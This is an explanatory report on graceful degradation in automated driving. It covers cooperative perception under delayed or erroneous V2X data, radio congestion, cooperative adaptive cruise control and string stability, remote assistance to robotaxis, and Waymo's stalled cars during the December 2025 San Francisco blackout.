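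Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, went beyond detection by having simulated vehicles drive with shared data. A roadside unit was always nearby, and the team kept only routes that the vehicle completed without violations when given perfect perception. They then delayed the shared data by 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, or added errors of up to 0.6 metres in each direction and 0.6 degrees of rotation. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for violations.

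| What the vehicle combines | Normal link | Delay | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Finished lists of objects | 78.9 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| Network features (F-Cooper) | 75.9 | 71.2 | 62.5 |
| Network features (V2X-ViT) | 81.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |
| Own sensors only | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

V2X-ViT performed best with a normal link, but it was the only system that did worse than the vehicle's own sensors alone when data came late. The other three still benefited from late data, so discarding everything older than half a second would probably have helped V2X-ViT and hurt the rest. Position errors made two systems worse than the vehicle's own sensors, but V2X-ViT was not one of them. Developers therefore have to test each system to set its limits. The differences between systems are uncertain, because the collision rates are all multiples of one nineteenth,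 which suggests that the test used only 19 routes. One extra collision would change a system's rate by about five percentage points.

Predicting movement reduces the harm from delay. *CoopTrack* (2025), a system that follows objects over time, lost 15.3% of its detection accuracy and 31.8% of its tracking accuracy when roadside data arrived 500 milliseconds late. A module that predicts how the scene has changed reduced these losses to 3.8% and 6.8%.

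Dropping packets at random tests a milder problem than a busy road may produce, because radio losses often come in runs. In *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025), randomly dropping 30% of the shared data lowered average precision by only 0.6 points. *Mode 0* (2026) models a heavily loaded channel on which the longest gap in each episode left data about 841 milliseconds old on average, or roughly seven lost messages in a row. If 30% of messages were lost independently, all seven messages in a given run would be lost only about once in 4,600 times.

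### When the radio channel fills up

Vehicles and roadside units share a limited radio channel. *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (Bazzi, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with direct cellular radio, each vehicle listens for slots that others have reserved and picks randomly from the rest. Two vehicles that cannot hear each other may pick the same slot. If they have reserved it for a series of messages, their transmissions can keep colliding until one vehicle picks again, and they get no acknowledgement that would reveal the problem. Sending every message several times improves the chance that one copy gets through, but also fills the channel faster.

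AlSaqabi (2026), in *Age of Information Under DCC Rate Constraints for V2I Broadcast*, calculates how much of the channel Wi-Fi-based radios use. A vehicle that sends ten messages a second occupies about 0.5% of it. A roadside unit with a range of 300 metres receives messages from each vehicle for 54 seconds at 40 km/h, so a flow of 2,000 vehicles an hour puts 30 of them in range and uses 15% of the channel. If the same flow slows to 10 km/h, 120 vehicles are in range and need 60%.

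European rules make stations send less often as the channel gets busier. In AlSaqabi's model with a target load of 50%, a roadside unit can send 14 messages a second with 99 vehicles and four with 100, and it drops to its minimum rate with 101. This is close to the abrupt loss that graceful degradation should prevent. The drop should be more gradual in practice, because the rules also slow the vehicles' own messages, which the model keeps constant. On traffic counts from four junctions in Kuwait City, the same target load kept the average message age below two milliseconds even at peak hours. But AlSaqabi lets roadside units send up to about 2,000 messages a second, while ordinary units send ten.

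Arockiasamy and Vinel (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data*, found even less radio congestion. They simulated a radio in each of more than 110,000 vehicles recorded by drone on German motorways, and the channel was busy less than 10% of the time on average. The simulated vehicles send messages mainly when they have moved or turned, so cars at junctions sent one only every 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. This weakens the worry about traffic jams, since stationary cars send little. However, each recording covers only about 420 metres of road, and real radios would also pick up vehicles beyond it. The simulation also includes only basic status messages. Shared-perception messages add to the load, but another simulation study, *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (2026), found that making them smaller or rarer reduced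 congestion but lost some information.

Vehicles can measure how busy the channel is, so they can slow down before messages are lost. They can also drop routine messages first. Under the congestion control in *Resilience of Task-Oriented V2X Networks to Incomplete Information Sharing* (2026), a station drops a message if the station has used more than its share of the channel, and that share depends on the message's priority.

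### Grading the road's support

A vehicle also needs to know what help a road offers. Carreras, Daura and colleagues (2018), in *Road infrastructure support levels for automated driving*, proposed five levels, which the EU project INFRAMIX developed further:

- E: a conventional road, where vehicles must recognise everything themselves.
- D: a digital map that includes permanent signs.
- C: digital information on changing conditions, such as roadworks and variable speed limits.
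- B: roadside sensors that report the movements of individual vehicles in real time.
- A: guidance for individual vehicles or groups, based on those movements.

According to CORDIS, the EU's research results service, INFRAMIX found that adjusting the time gaps between vehicles could improve traffic efficiency by more than 50%, and that delays at bottlenecks could fall by more than 14%, even with few connected automated vehicles. These results apply to roads with working equipment. Connected Automated Driving's *Infrastructure support levels for automated driving* is more relevant to degradation. It reports that the Austrian motorway operator ASFINAG keeps the levels in a database that could later be used to upgrade or downgrade road segments as conditions change. If the sensors on a level B segment failed, vehicles that need level B could leave it or slow down. Notice of the downgrade might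 have to travel over the failing link, so a level should expire automatically unless it is regularly renewed.

### Vehicles leaving automation together

TransAID, another EU project, dealt with places where many automated vehicles reach the limits of their ODD at once and ask their drivers to take over. In an invented example, 600 such vehicles an hour reach some roadworks, and 5% of drivers miss the request. Thirty vehicles an hour then stop near the same spot. If roadside equipment sends the vehicles a path through the roadworks that lets 90% of them stay in automated mode, only three an hour stop.

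The TransAID project worked on several forms of road support: sending vehicles a path, giving speed and lane advice, separating automated from ordinary traffic, spreading takeover requests along the road, and guiding vehicles to a free space when they must stop. Its simulations and trials indicated that such support can sharply reduce takeovers and emergency stops, and therefore the risk of blocked roads. The simulations in TransAID's *Assessment of traffic management procedures in Transition Areas* depend on the project's own models of how drivers and automated vehicles behave, and the real-world tests used prototypes to establish feasibility, so the results are better evidence that the measures can work than of how much they would help on a busy road. A vehicle without a driver benefits most from the path, which can make a stop unnecessary, and from the free space reserved for it, which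 gives it somewhere to stop when the shoulder is full.

### China's vehicle-road-cloud programme

China is running the largest test of vehicles' dependence on roadside data. Its vehicle-road-cloud programme connects vehicles to roadside sensors and regional computing platforms. *Over 20,000 test licenses for intelligent connected vehicles issued in China* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports that by July 2026, twenty pilot cities had installed more than 60,000 devices that served over 100,000 vehicles. *Chongqing's 'digital roads' serve as training grounds for smarter vehicles* (People's Daily Online) describes a 50-kilometre network. When a pedestrian stepped onto a crossing there, roadside sensors sent the data to the cloud, which triggered a command for an automated car to slow down.

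In September, nine government departments published an industry plan for 2026 to 2030 that calls for more research on connectivity. In October, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that the industry ministry intended to expand direct-communication networks, digitise signals and road markings, and continue the pilots. The ministry also wants to "actively explore sustainable business models", which suggests it has not decided who will pay for the equipment in the long run.

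The published figures count devices, vehicles and kilometres. They would be more useful for judging safety if they included how often messages were late or wrong, or what vehicles did when the cloud was unavailable. In the Chongqing example, the sensor, the connection to the cloud, the cloud itself and the link to the car must all work in time for the car to respond to the pedestrian. If each were available 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, the chain would be down for about 35 hours a year.

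### Should roads carry part of the safety burden?

Supporters of roadside equipment point out that no on-board sensor can see through a lorry. A sensor on a pole has a better view and serves every connected vehicle that passes. Pechinger's *Evaluation of Collective Perception using Roadside ITS Stations for Urban Automated Driving* found in simulations that roadside perception could resolve serious conflicts between automated cars and cyclists. Fraunhofer IVI (2023) also expects road support to extend the ODD, especially in complex traffic. Human drivers already rely on roads for part of their safety, since they would be in danger if traffic lights showed green to two conflicting directions.

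The opposing position is that a vehicle must be safe even when all its outside links fail. Many different authorities maintain roads, and a manufacturer can't guarantee equipment it doesn't control. A power cut that turns off a signal may also shut down its roadside unit, so the vehicle can lose road data when it most needs it. Mass stoppages of robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan, covered in a later section, show how one shared failure can affect many vehicles at once. Vehicles travelling in closely spaced lines must also widen their gaps if they lose each other's data.

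These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a car can stay safe without a link by slowing down. It can use roadside data to drive faster past a blind junction, provided that it can slow down in time if the link fails. Dependence is also easier to defend where stopping is safe, as in automated valet parking at walking pace. The dispute is hardest to settle where roadside data prevents crashes that a self-sufficient vehicle would have even if it drove as carefully as a good human driver. If a developer refuses to rely on roadside data there, cyclists that a roadside sensor would have detected may get hurt.

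Deciding such a case would require comparing the crashes that road data prevents with those it causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that it prevents two crashes per ten million junction crossings. If an undetected wrong message occurs once in 100,000 crossings and leads to a crash 1% of the time, the data causes one crash per ten million crossings, and relying on it is worthwhile. If such messages are ten times as common, the data causes ten crashes, and the vehicle should use it only to be more cautious.

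Crash investigators could record how often a roadside sensor would have detected the other person in time when the vehicle did not. Road authorities could publish how often their data is missing or wrong, and how often it fails at the same time as the signals. The most direct test would be for operators to randomly switch off road data for some trips by the same vehicles on the same streets, with the self-sufficient fallback active, and compare hard braking, near misses and delays. If the data made trips much safer and undetected errors were rare, that would favour relying on both vehicles and roadside equipment. If the vehicles did about as well without the data, or if errors were common, the money would be better spent on the vehicles' own sensors.

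## Lines of vehicles that amplify disturbances

Vehicles that follow each other closely depend on data from each other as well as from the road, and losing that data can disrupt traffic far behind the vehicles that lost it. Even when every data link works and every car keeps a reasonable distance, slight braking at the front can grow into a standstill further back.

### String stability

A line of vehicles is string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes backwards. Engineers check this with regular oscillations. If the speed of the front car swings by 1 m/s either side of its average, the next car settles into the same rhythm but may swing by 1.1 m/s. The ratio between the two depends on how fast the oscillation is. A transfer function Γ, which describes how one car's speed responds to the speed of the car ahead, gives the ratio for every frequency ω. The line is string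 stable if

|Γ(jω)| ≤ 1 for every ω,

where j is the square root of −1.

In a line of identical cars, the ratios multiply. An amplification of 1.1 per car turns a 2 m/s dip in speed into 2 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 5.2 m/s after ten cars. After 25 cars it would be nearly 22 m/s, enough to stop traffic that was moving at 75 km/h. A real dip combines many frequencies, so its growth also depends on how long and how abrupt it is.

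### Cruise control with and without radio

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses a car's own sensors, usually radar, to measure the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. It typically aims for a fixed time gap, so the following distance grows with speed. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also receives the acceleration of the car ahead by radio.

The radio data reach the following car before its radar can reliably measure any change. If the car ahead starts braking at 2 m/s², then after 0.3 seconds it is only 0.6 m/s slower, and the distance has shrunk by 9 centimetres. Radar has to separate these small changes from noise, whereas a radio message can include the braking directly. The follower can therefore brake sooner and less sharply.

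A simple controller shows how much this helps. It sets the follower's acceleration to

k₁ × (distance error) + k₂ × (speed difference) + k₃ × (acceleration of the car ahead),

where the distance error is the actual distance minus the desired one, and the desired distance grows with speed according to the time gap h. If the car carries out commands instantly, the transfer function is

Γ(s) = (k₃s² + k₂s + k₁) / (s² + (k₂ + k₁h)s + k₁).

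For k₃ between 0 and 1, its magnitude stays at or below 1 at every frequency if

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2(1 − k₃).

With plain ACC, k₃ is zero and the right-hand side is 2. The more weight the controller can give to the acceleration of the car ahead, the shorter the gap can be.

### Estimating the missing acceleration

If the radio link fails, a CACC car can simply become an ACC car, which needs a much longer gap. Ploeg and colleagues (2015), in *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, proposed an intermediate mode:

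1. In normal operation, the follower receives the acceleration of the car ahead by radio and uses it in its controller.
2. If messages stop arriving for long enough, the follower switches to its own sensors.
3. It adds the relative speed from its radar to its own speed, which gives the speed of the car ahead. The rate at which that speed changes is the missing acceleration.
4. A filter smooths the estimate, because small radar errors cause large errors in a rate of change. The smoothing makes the estimate late.
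5. The controller uses the estimate in place of the radio data.

They reported that this gave noticeably better string stability than plain ACC in simulations and road tests.

The table applies the condition above to an invented controller with k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.7. It gives the radio data a weight of 0.8 and the less reliable estimate a weight of 0.4. The distances are for 90 km/h and include the 2-metre gap the cars would keep at a standstill. The lane capacities assume cars 5 metres long.

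| Mode | Weight k₃ | Minimum string-stable time gap | Distance | Lane capacity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACC with radio | 0.8 | 0.27 s | 9 m | 6,500 cars |
| Degraded CACC with estimate | 0.4 | 0.77 s | 21 m | 3,400 cars |
| Plain ACC | 0 | 1.22 s | 32 m | 2,400 cars |

Real engines and brakes respond with a delay, so cars need longer gaps. The intermediate mode should still avoid about half of the extra distance that a switch to plain ACC would require.

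### When only some messages arrive

Radio links often get worse without failing completely, for example when the channel is congested. *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* (2020) treats each message as arriving with probability γ. It shows that the average over many runs approaches the behaviour of a system without randomness, and uses this to derive a minimum time gap that depends on γ. A car can measure γ as it drives and adjust its gap.

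In the invented controller, losing half the messages at random has the same average effect as halving k₃, if the car adds nothing for a lost message. The minimum gap then rises from 0.27 to 0.77 seconds, so a car that uses its estimate as soon as messages become unreliable does about as well. But a single run can be worse than the average, for example if several messages in a row are lost just as the car ahead brakes.

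*Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) describes simulations of lines of 5 to 25 vehicles with up to 60% of messages lost. Lines that kept a constant time gap between vehicles were more string stable than those that kept a constant distance. Longer time gaps further improved stability but reduced the number of vehicles the road could carry.

More recently, Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation*, developed a controller that lengthens the gap only when it has to. Each car follows an imaginary car whose speed is a weighted average of the speeds of real cars ahead. In a line of identical cars, the two nearest are enough. If Δ is the time a car takes to adapt to a change of speed, τ the network delay and β the time gap, their condition becomes

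(Δ + τ)/2 ≤ β ≤ Δ + τ.

If Δ = 1 second, a car without radio needs a gap of 1 second. With a gap of 0.7 seconds and a network delay of 0.1 seconds, the controller gives 43% of the weight to the car directly ahead and 57% to the one in front of that. As the delay grows, the controller shifts weight to the farther car, which has all of it at 0.4 seconds. At longer delays the gap must grow, and at a delay of 1 second it would reach 1 second, so the radio would no longer have any advantage.

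Böhm and colleagues tested the controller in simulation and on small-scale vehicles. They proved that each car remains stable while the delay varies, which is necessary but not sufficient for a stable line. The controller also regulates the distance to the imaginary car, so a large disturbance farther ahead could unexpectedly change the distance to the real one.

### The danger while the gap is widening

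When a car loses its radio link, it is already too close to the car ahead. Suppose it is 9 metres behind at 90 km/h when the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s². If the follower brakes equally hard but half a second later, it needs a gap of 12.5 metres to avoid a collision. With only 9 metres, it hits the car ahead at about 11 km/h, or faster if its brakes are weaker.

To reach the plain ACC distance of 32 metres, the car must fall back about another 23 metres. If it drives 2 m/s slower than the car ahead, this takes about 12 seconds. Falling back to the intermediate distance of 21 metres takes about half as long.

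The manoeuvre is harder when every car in a line loses the link at once. If each of nine followers drives 2 m/s slower than the car directly ahead, the last one drives 18 m/s slower than the leader, at 25 km/h instead of 90, which creates a traffic jam. If each car falls back at 0.2 m/s, the last car is only 1.8 m/s slower than the leader, but the gaps take two minutes to open. A developer could reduce the problem by making the normal gaps longer, but the road would then carry somewhat fewer cars.

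When a car switches controllers, the safe distance between cars depends on what each car can still measure. *Fault tolerancy in cooperative adaptive cruise control* presents an algorithm that calculates this distance in real time from whatever sensor data are available. An abrupt switch can also cause a jolt, so *Control reconfiguration for cooperative adaptive cruise control ensuring safety and comfort* proposes blending the commands of several controllers, with weights that change gradually.

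Like patchy fog, a patchy link could make a car repeatedly widen and narrow its gap. Böhm and colleagues want the gap to change only in response to lasting changes in the network, but they leave the rule for telling lasting changes from brief ones to later research.

### Traffic jams without a cause

The main experiments on lines of real cars date from before 2025. In 2008, a Japanese team put 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track and asked the drivers to keep to 30 km/h. Although the track had no bottleneck, small differences in speed grew until some cars briefly stopped.

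Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, repeated the experiment with 10 to 40 cars on a 314-metre circle inside a baseball stadium. Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars. Jams formed with 28 or more, although with 28 to 30 cars, traffic at the same density could either flow freely or jam. In one session with 30 cars, a jam moved backwards around the circle at about 20 km/h, as jams do on real expressways.

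These results come mainly from the second day. On the first day, the drivers were extremely cautious, and speed variations did not increase even with 40 cars. Tadaki and colleagues therefore used only the warm-up sessions from that day, which makes their estimate of the critical density less general. Still, the discarded sessions suggest that the way people drive can prevent a jam at densities where one would otherwise form.

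### One car that damps the waves

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether changing how one car drives could dissipate these waves. They put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circle and told the drivers to close any gap that opened. After a wave had formed, one car began to drive at roughly the average speed of the traffic. It let a gap open when the cars ahead sped up and used that space when they slowed down, so it rarely had to brake.

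In experiment A, a computer held the car to a speed that the team set, unless the car ahead was too close. In experiment B, a trained human driver did the same. In experiment C, a computer calculated the target speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds. The table compares traffic during the first wave with traffic during the best controlled period.

| Experiment | Speed variation (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per vehicle-km) | Vehicles per hour |
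|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: computer, set speed | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B: trained driver | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C: computer, own average | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The evidence for the damping effect is good. In experiment A, the wave came back when the team raised the set speed from 7.5 to 8 m/s, weakened when they lowered it again, and returned after they switched the control off. Experiment B shows that the benefit comes from the driving style and does not require automation.

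The evidence for higher capacity is weaker. Flow fell slightly in experiment C, and in experiment A it peaked at 2,133 vehicles per hour after the control was switched off. The table also shows the best period of each run, and Stern and colleagues report only one run of each experiment. On a circle, the controlled car is both ahead of and behind all the others, and nobody can change lanes into the gap in front of it.

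Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, tested the idea on a four-lane stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, as part of an experiment with 100 automated vehicles. Using a roadside system that recorded all the traffic, they found that a single controlled car in one lane reduced speed oscillations and the differences in speed between vehicles. The highway is a more realistic setting than a circle, but the team could not observe the same traffic without the controlled car.

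### Production cars that amplify

A controlled car can damp waves only if its developer designs it to. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested the ACC of seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. Each car followed a lead car through planned speed changes, for a total of more than 1,200 miles (1,900 km) of recorded driving. The team then fitted a model to each car's behaviour and found that all seven were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance.

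The fitted values of k₁ and k₂ are too low for string stability at the time gaps the cars keep. The model has the same form as the simple controller above, but with a sensor delay and no radio. For one sedan at its shortest setting, k₁ is 0.052, k₂ is 0.338 and the time gap h is 0.82 seconds, so k₁h² + 2k₂h is about 0.6, while string stability requires at least 2. With the same k₁ and k₂, the car would need a gap of about 2.5 seconds even without the delay. At its longest setting, the gap is 2.05 seconds, but the car also responds more gently, so the sum is still only 0.7.

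The team confirmed the result with seven of these sedans in a line behind a lead car at 50 mph (80 km/h). The lead car slowed by 6 mph. Each follower slowed more than the one ahead, with the drop in speed growing by an average factor of about 1.23 per car. The last car slowed by 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed for its ACC, and the system handed control back to the driver. A simulation with the fitted model had predicted a drop of only 21 mph for the last car.

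A line of cars can damp some disturbances even when their ACC is string unstable. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found this for a moderately long line in a separate test of a 2015 luxury electric car, reported in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*. The sedan's fitted model behaves similarly, amplifying oscillations with periods longer than about 19 seconds and damping faster ones.

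Neither study shows that ACC makes traffic worse overall, because human drivers also amplify disturbances and might do so more strongly. The cars are also several years old, and newer software may behave differently.

### Safe gaps in an unstable line

The line of sedans is a hard case for graceful degradation because a small slowdown at the front grew large enough to switch off the ACC at the back, although no car had a fault. If the growth had continued at the same rate, the eleventh follower would have come to a standstill. According to the fitted model, each car had a sensor delay of just under a second and kept about 26 metres behind the one ahead at 50 mph. With that delay, the follower would need about 21 metres if both cars braked equally hard, so every gap was safe by this measure.

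The radio-linked cars 9 metres apart are string stable, but they can still collide if one of them brakes half a second late. Böhm and colleagues point out that string stability does not guarantee that cars won't collide, and they use a stricter condition called external positivity, under which a positive input always produces a positive output. Applied to the distance between cars, this means that the distance never falls below its minimum as long as the lead car keeps moving forwards and the cars behave as modelled.

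A developer therefore has to check the safety of each gap and the behaviour of the whole line separately. In a mixed line, the amplification factors of the different cars multiply, so one car that halves a disturbance can cancel the effect of three cars that each amplify it by a factor of 1.23. Driverless cars from the same fleet share software, so if that software amplifies a disturbance, every car in a line of them adds to it.

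## Remote help, and failures that hit a whole fleet at once

Cars in the same fleet share driving software, a mobile network, a cloud service and a small group of people who answer requests for help. This normally works well because few cars need help at the same time, but a power cut or a network failure can leave hundreds needing it at once.

### Advice and remote driving

A remote assistant only advises the automated driving system (ADS), which keeps driving. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time.

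In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, replied that its specialists cannot steer or brake a lorry, as Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains. The lorry follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. In a letter that the senator published together with Interiano's, Waymo describes a request for help roughly like this:

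1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It stays in control and goes on looking for its own answer.
2. Software assigns the question to a free assistant who has a certificate for that type of request.
3. The assistant answers, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. The ADS checks the answer against its current surroundings and accepts, delays or rejects it.
5. The assistant returns to the pool and waits for a request from any car.

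Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. It describes one case in which a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Some companies also allow limited remote driving as a last resort. Tesla's staff can take direct control of a robotaxi that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. The company said in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

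According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once. Half of the assistants work in the Philippines. A specialist team in the United States handles the more complex jobs, such as responding to collisions and talking to the police.

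### What delay does

A remote driver sees the video late, and the car receives the driver's commands late. If the delay is 250 milliseconds each way and the driver takes one second to react, the car starts braking 1.5 seconds after a hazard appears. At 50 km/h it travels 21 metres in that time, compared with 14 metres for an equally alert driver on board. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the delay adds only about 2 metres, which is a good reason for the limit.

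*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, lists the delays that companies disclosed. The last column shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h during the usual delay.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 1.4–1.9 m |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | 3.5 m |
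| Motional, vehicle to assistant | 300 ms | 4.2 m |
| Motional, assistant to vehicle | 80 ms | 1.1 m |

May Mobility gave a worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds, and Zoox gave 333. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but the office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance.

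Its report treats long delays as a danger in both cases. The danger is much smaller for assistance, as long as the ADS actually checks each answer before acting on it. Waymo says an answer takes seconds in total, so an extra tenth of a second of network delay hardly matters. The wait for a free assistant can matter much more, because it has no natural upper limit.

### What happens when the link drops

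A car that only takes advice can in principle keep driving when it loses its connection. Waymo says that its cars will continue safely until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Aurora's requirement is broader because it covers any failure by a specialist to respond. The lorry's safety should not suffer, and it makes a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. If the link works but nobody is free to answer, a car that pulls over only after losing its connection could wait at a junction for several minutes. To prevent this, a developer needs a time limit on the answer as well as on the connection.

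If the link fails during remote driving, nobody is driving unless something on board takes over. To reduce the danger, engineers have proposed route planners that avoid streets with poor coverage and lower the car's speed where the connection is weak. The remote driver can also keep a corridor ahead of the car clear so that it has room to brake if the link fails. These measures help, but developers cannot guarantee the link because it depends on masts they do not own and on how many other people are using them.

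Brettin and colleagues propose permitting remote operation only where the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) by itself, so that the safety argument does not depend on the connection. They call the permitted conditions a teleoperation operational design domain and apply the same rule to remote driving and remote assistance. If the vehicle approaches the edge of that domain, it must hand control back to the ADS or stop while it still can. A poor connection then interrupts the trip without leaving the vehicle uncontrolled, so developers can manage the connection's quality without certifying it as a safety-critical part.

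The proposal limits where remote operators can drive a vehicle. They can take it into places the ADS cannot handle only if the stopping system can cope there. A system that only has to stop in roadworks should be easier to build than one that drives through them, but it still has to detect the workers. Brettin and colleagues allow for possible exceptions, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster, where the danger of staying may exceed the danger of driving without a fallback.

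British guidance in BSI Flex 1886, which Brettin and colleagues cite, similarly requires enough self-driving capability on board to perform an MRM when the link degrades or fails. ISO 23793-1 is less consistent with the proposal because it treats the MRM as a function of the ADS, whereas the proposal relies on a separate system. Neither the proposal nor these standards address what happens when a whole fleet loses its links at once.

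### When the advice is wrong

All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but a case that the news site TechYes places in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on this. According to the senator's account of a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

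An ADS can reject a remote assistant's bad advice more easily when it can check that advice against its own sensor data. If an assistant suggests a path with a cyclist on it, the car can compare the path with its lidar data. But a car often requests help because it cannot interpret what its sensors detect, so this check works worst on the questions where the car most needs help. If an assistant wrongly answers that a bus is not loading children, the car may have no reliable way to check that answer.

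The developer could treat such answers like the roadside messages discussed earlier, and let one assistant's answer make the car more cautious but not less. A car stopped for a school bus, for example, might wait until two assistants agree that it can go. But that would double the work for such requests, and the supply of assistants is limited.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they may also ask an assistant to confirm before they proceed. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, causing delays that contributed to congestion.

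A resident reported a stalled Waymo car to the city moments after the blackout started at 2:30 p.m., according to a news report reposted by Lightsource. At 4 p.m. the company told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still carrying passengers. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but the messages in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) suggest that nobody told the mayor straight away. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote that all the locations he had reported were clear.

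City supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The Voice of San Francisco gives the exact number as 1,593. A summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, lists more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that probably confuses stops with cars. Waymo told The Voice that just over 800 of its cars had entered the blackout area, so each stopped about twice on average. Since every stop lasted at least two minutes, the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total.

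Crews had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, and the city's first responders handled at least two of those. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, told the hearing that responders had moved many of the stalled cars, so they may have handled more than two.

SFCTA reports that at least three of the cars also directly obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site that summarises a Fast Company investigation based on public records, reports that the hotline calls took nearly three hours in total and that calls to 911 rose by 40%.

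Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline, so emergency crews struggled to get help while the cars were waiting for it too. A firefighter beside a stalled car could see what needed to happen but could not quickly reach anyone who could arrange it.

### How a queue builds up

Remote assistance can fall behind quickly when requests arrive faster than assistants can clear them. Suppose 70 assistants are available and each request takes one minute, so they can clear 70 requests a minute. If 100 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute and reaches 300 after ten minutes. A new request then waits a little over four minutes (300/70) before an assistant looks at it.

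This version assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue gets. In a real fleet, a car that is waiting at one junction does not reach the next one, so it sends no new requests. Suppose 800 cars are in the area and each asks for help after every eight minutes of driving, which gives 100 requests a minute at first. If W is the waiting time in minutes, each car goes through a cycle of 8 minutes of driving, W of waiting and 1 of help. The queue stops growing when

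800 / (9 + W) = 70,

which gives W ≈ 2.4 minutes. At that point 560 cars are driving, 70 are getting help and 170 are waiting. The queue levels off, but only because so many cars have stopped.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as these variations show.

| Assumption | Cars waiting | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 70 assistants, one minute per request | 170 | 2.4 min |
| Only 35 assistants free for this city | 485 | 13.9 min |
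| 70 assistants, two minutes per request | 450 | 12.9 min |
| 70 assistants, cars ask half as often | No lasting queue | Short |

Halving the number of assistants makes the wait almost six times as long. That is a realistic worry because Waymo's assistants serve several cities, and not all of them are certified for every type of request.

The model also leaves out how traffic affects the number of requests. A waiting car can block others behind it, which may then send their own requests, so demand could rise as the queue grows. But heavy traffic also keeps cars from reaching the next dark signal, which reduces the number of requests.

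### Overloaded staff or a lost connection?

Waymo blames the backlog. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that the cars had managed the early part of the blackout without many difficulties, and that the requests overloaded the system as the evening went on. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another account alongside this one. It reports that the 5G mobile network failed with the power and that the cars lost contact with their base. Most pulled over and parked, but 63 reportedly stopped in intersections and waited for human commands. (SFCTA uses the same number for cars that crews retrieved, so one of the two descriptions may be mistaken.)

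The backlog is good evidence that many cars still had a connection, because only requests that arrived could join the queue. Waymo also had little to gain by falsely blaming its own staffing when it could have blamed the phone network.

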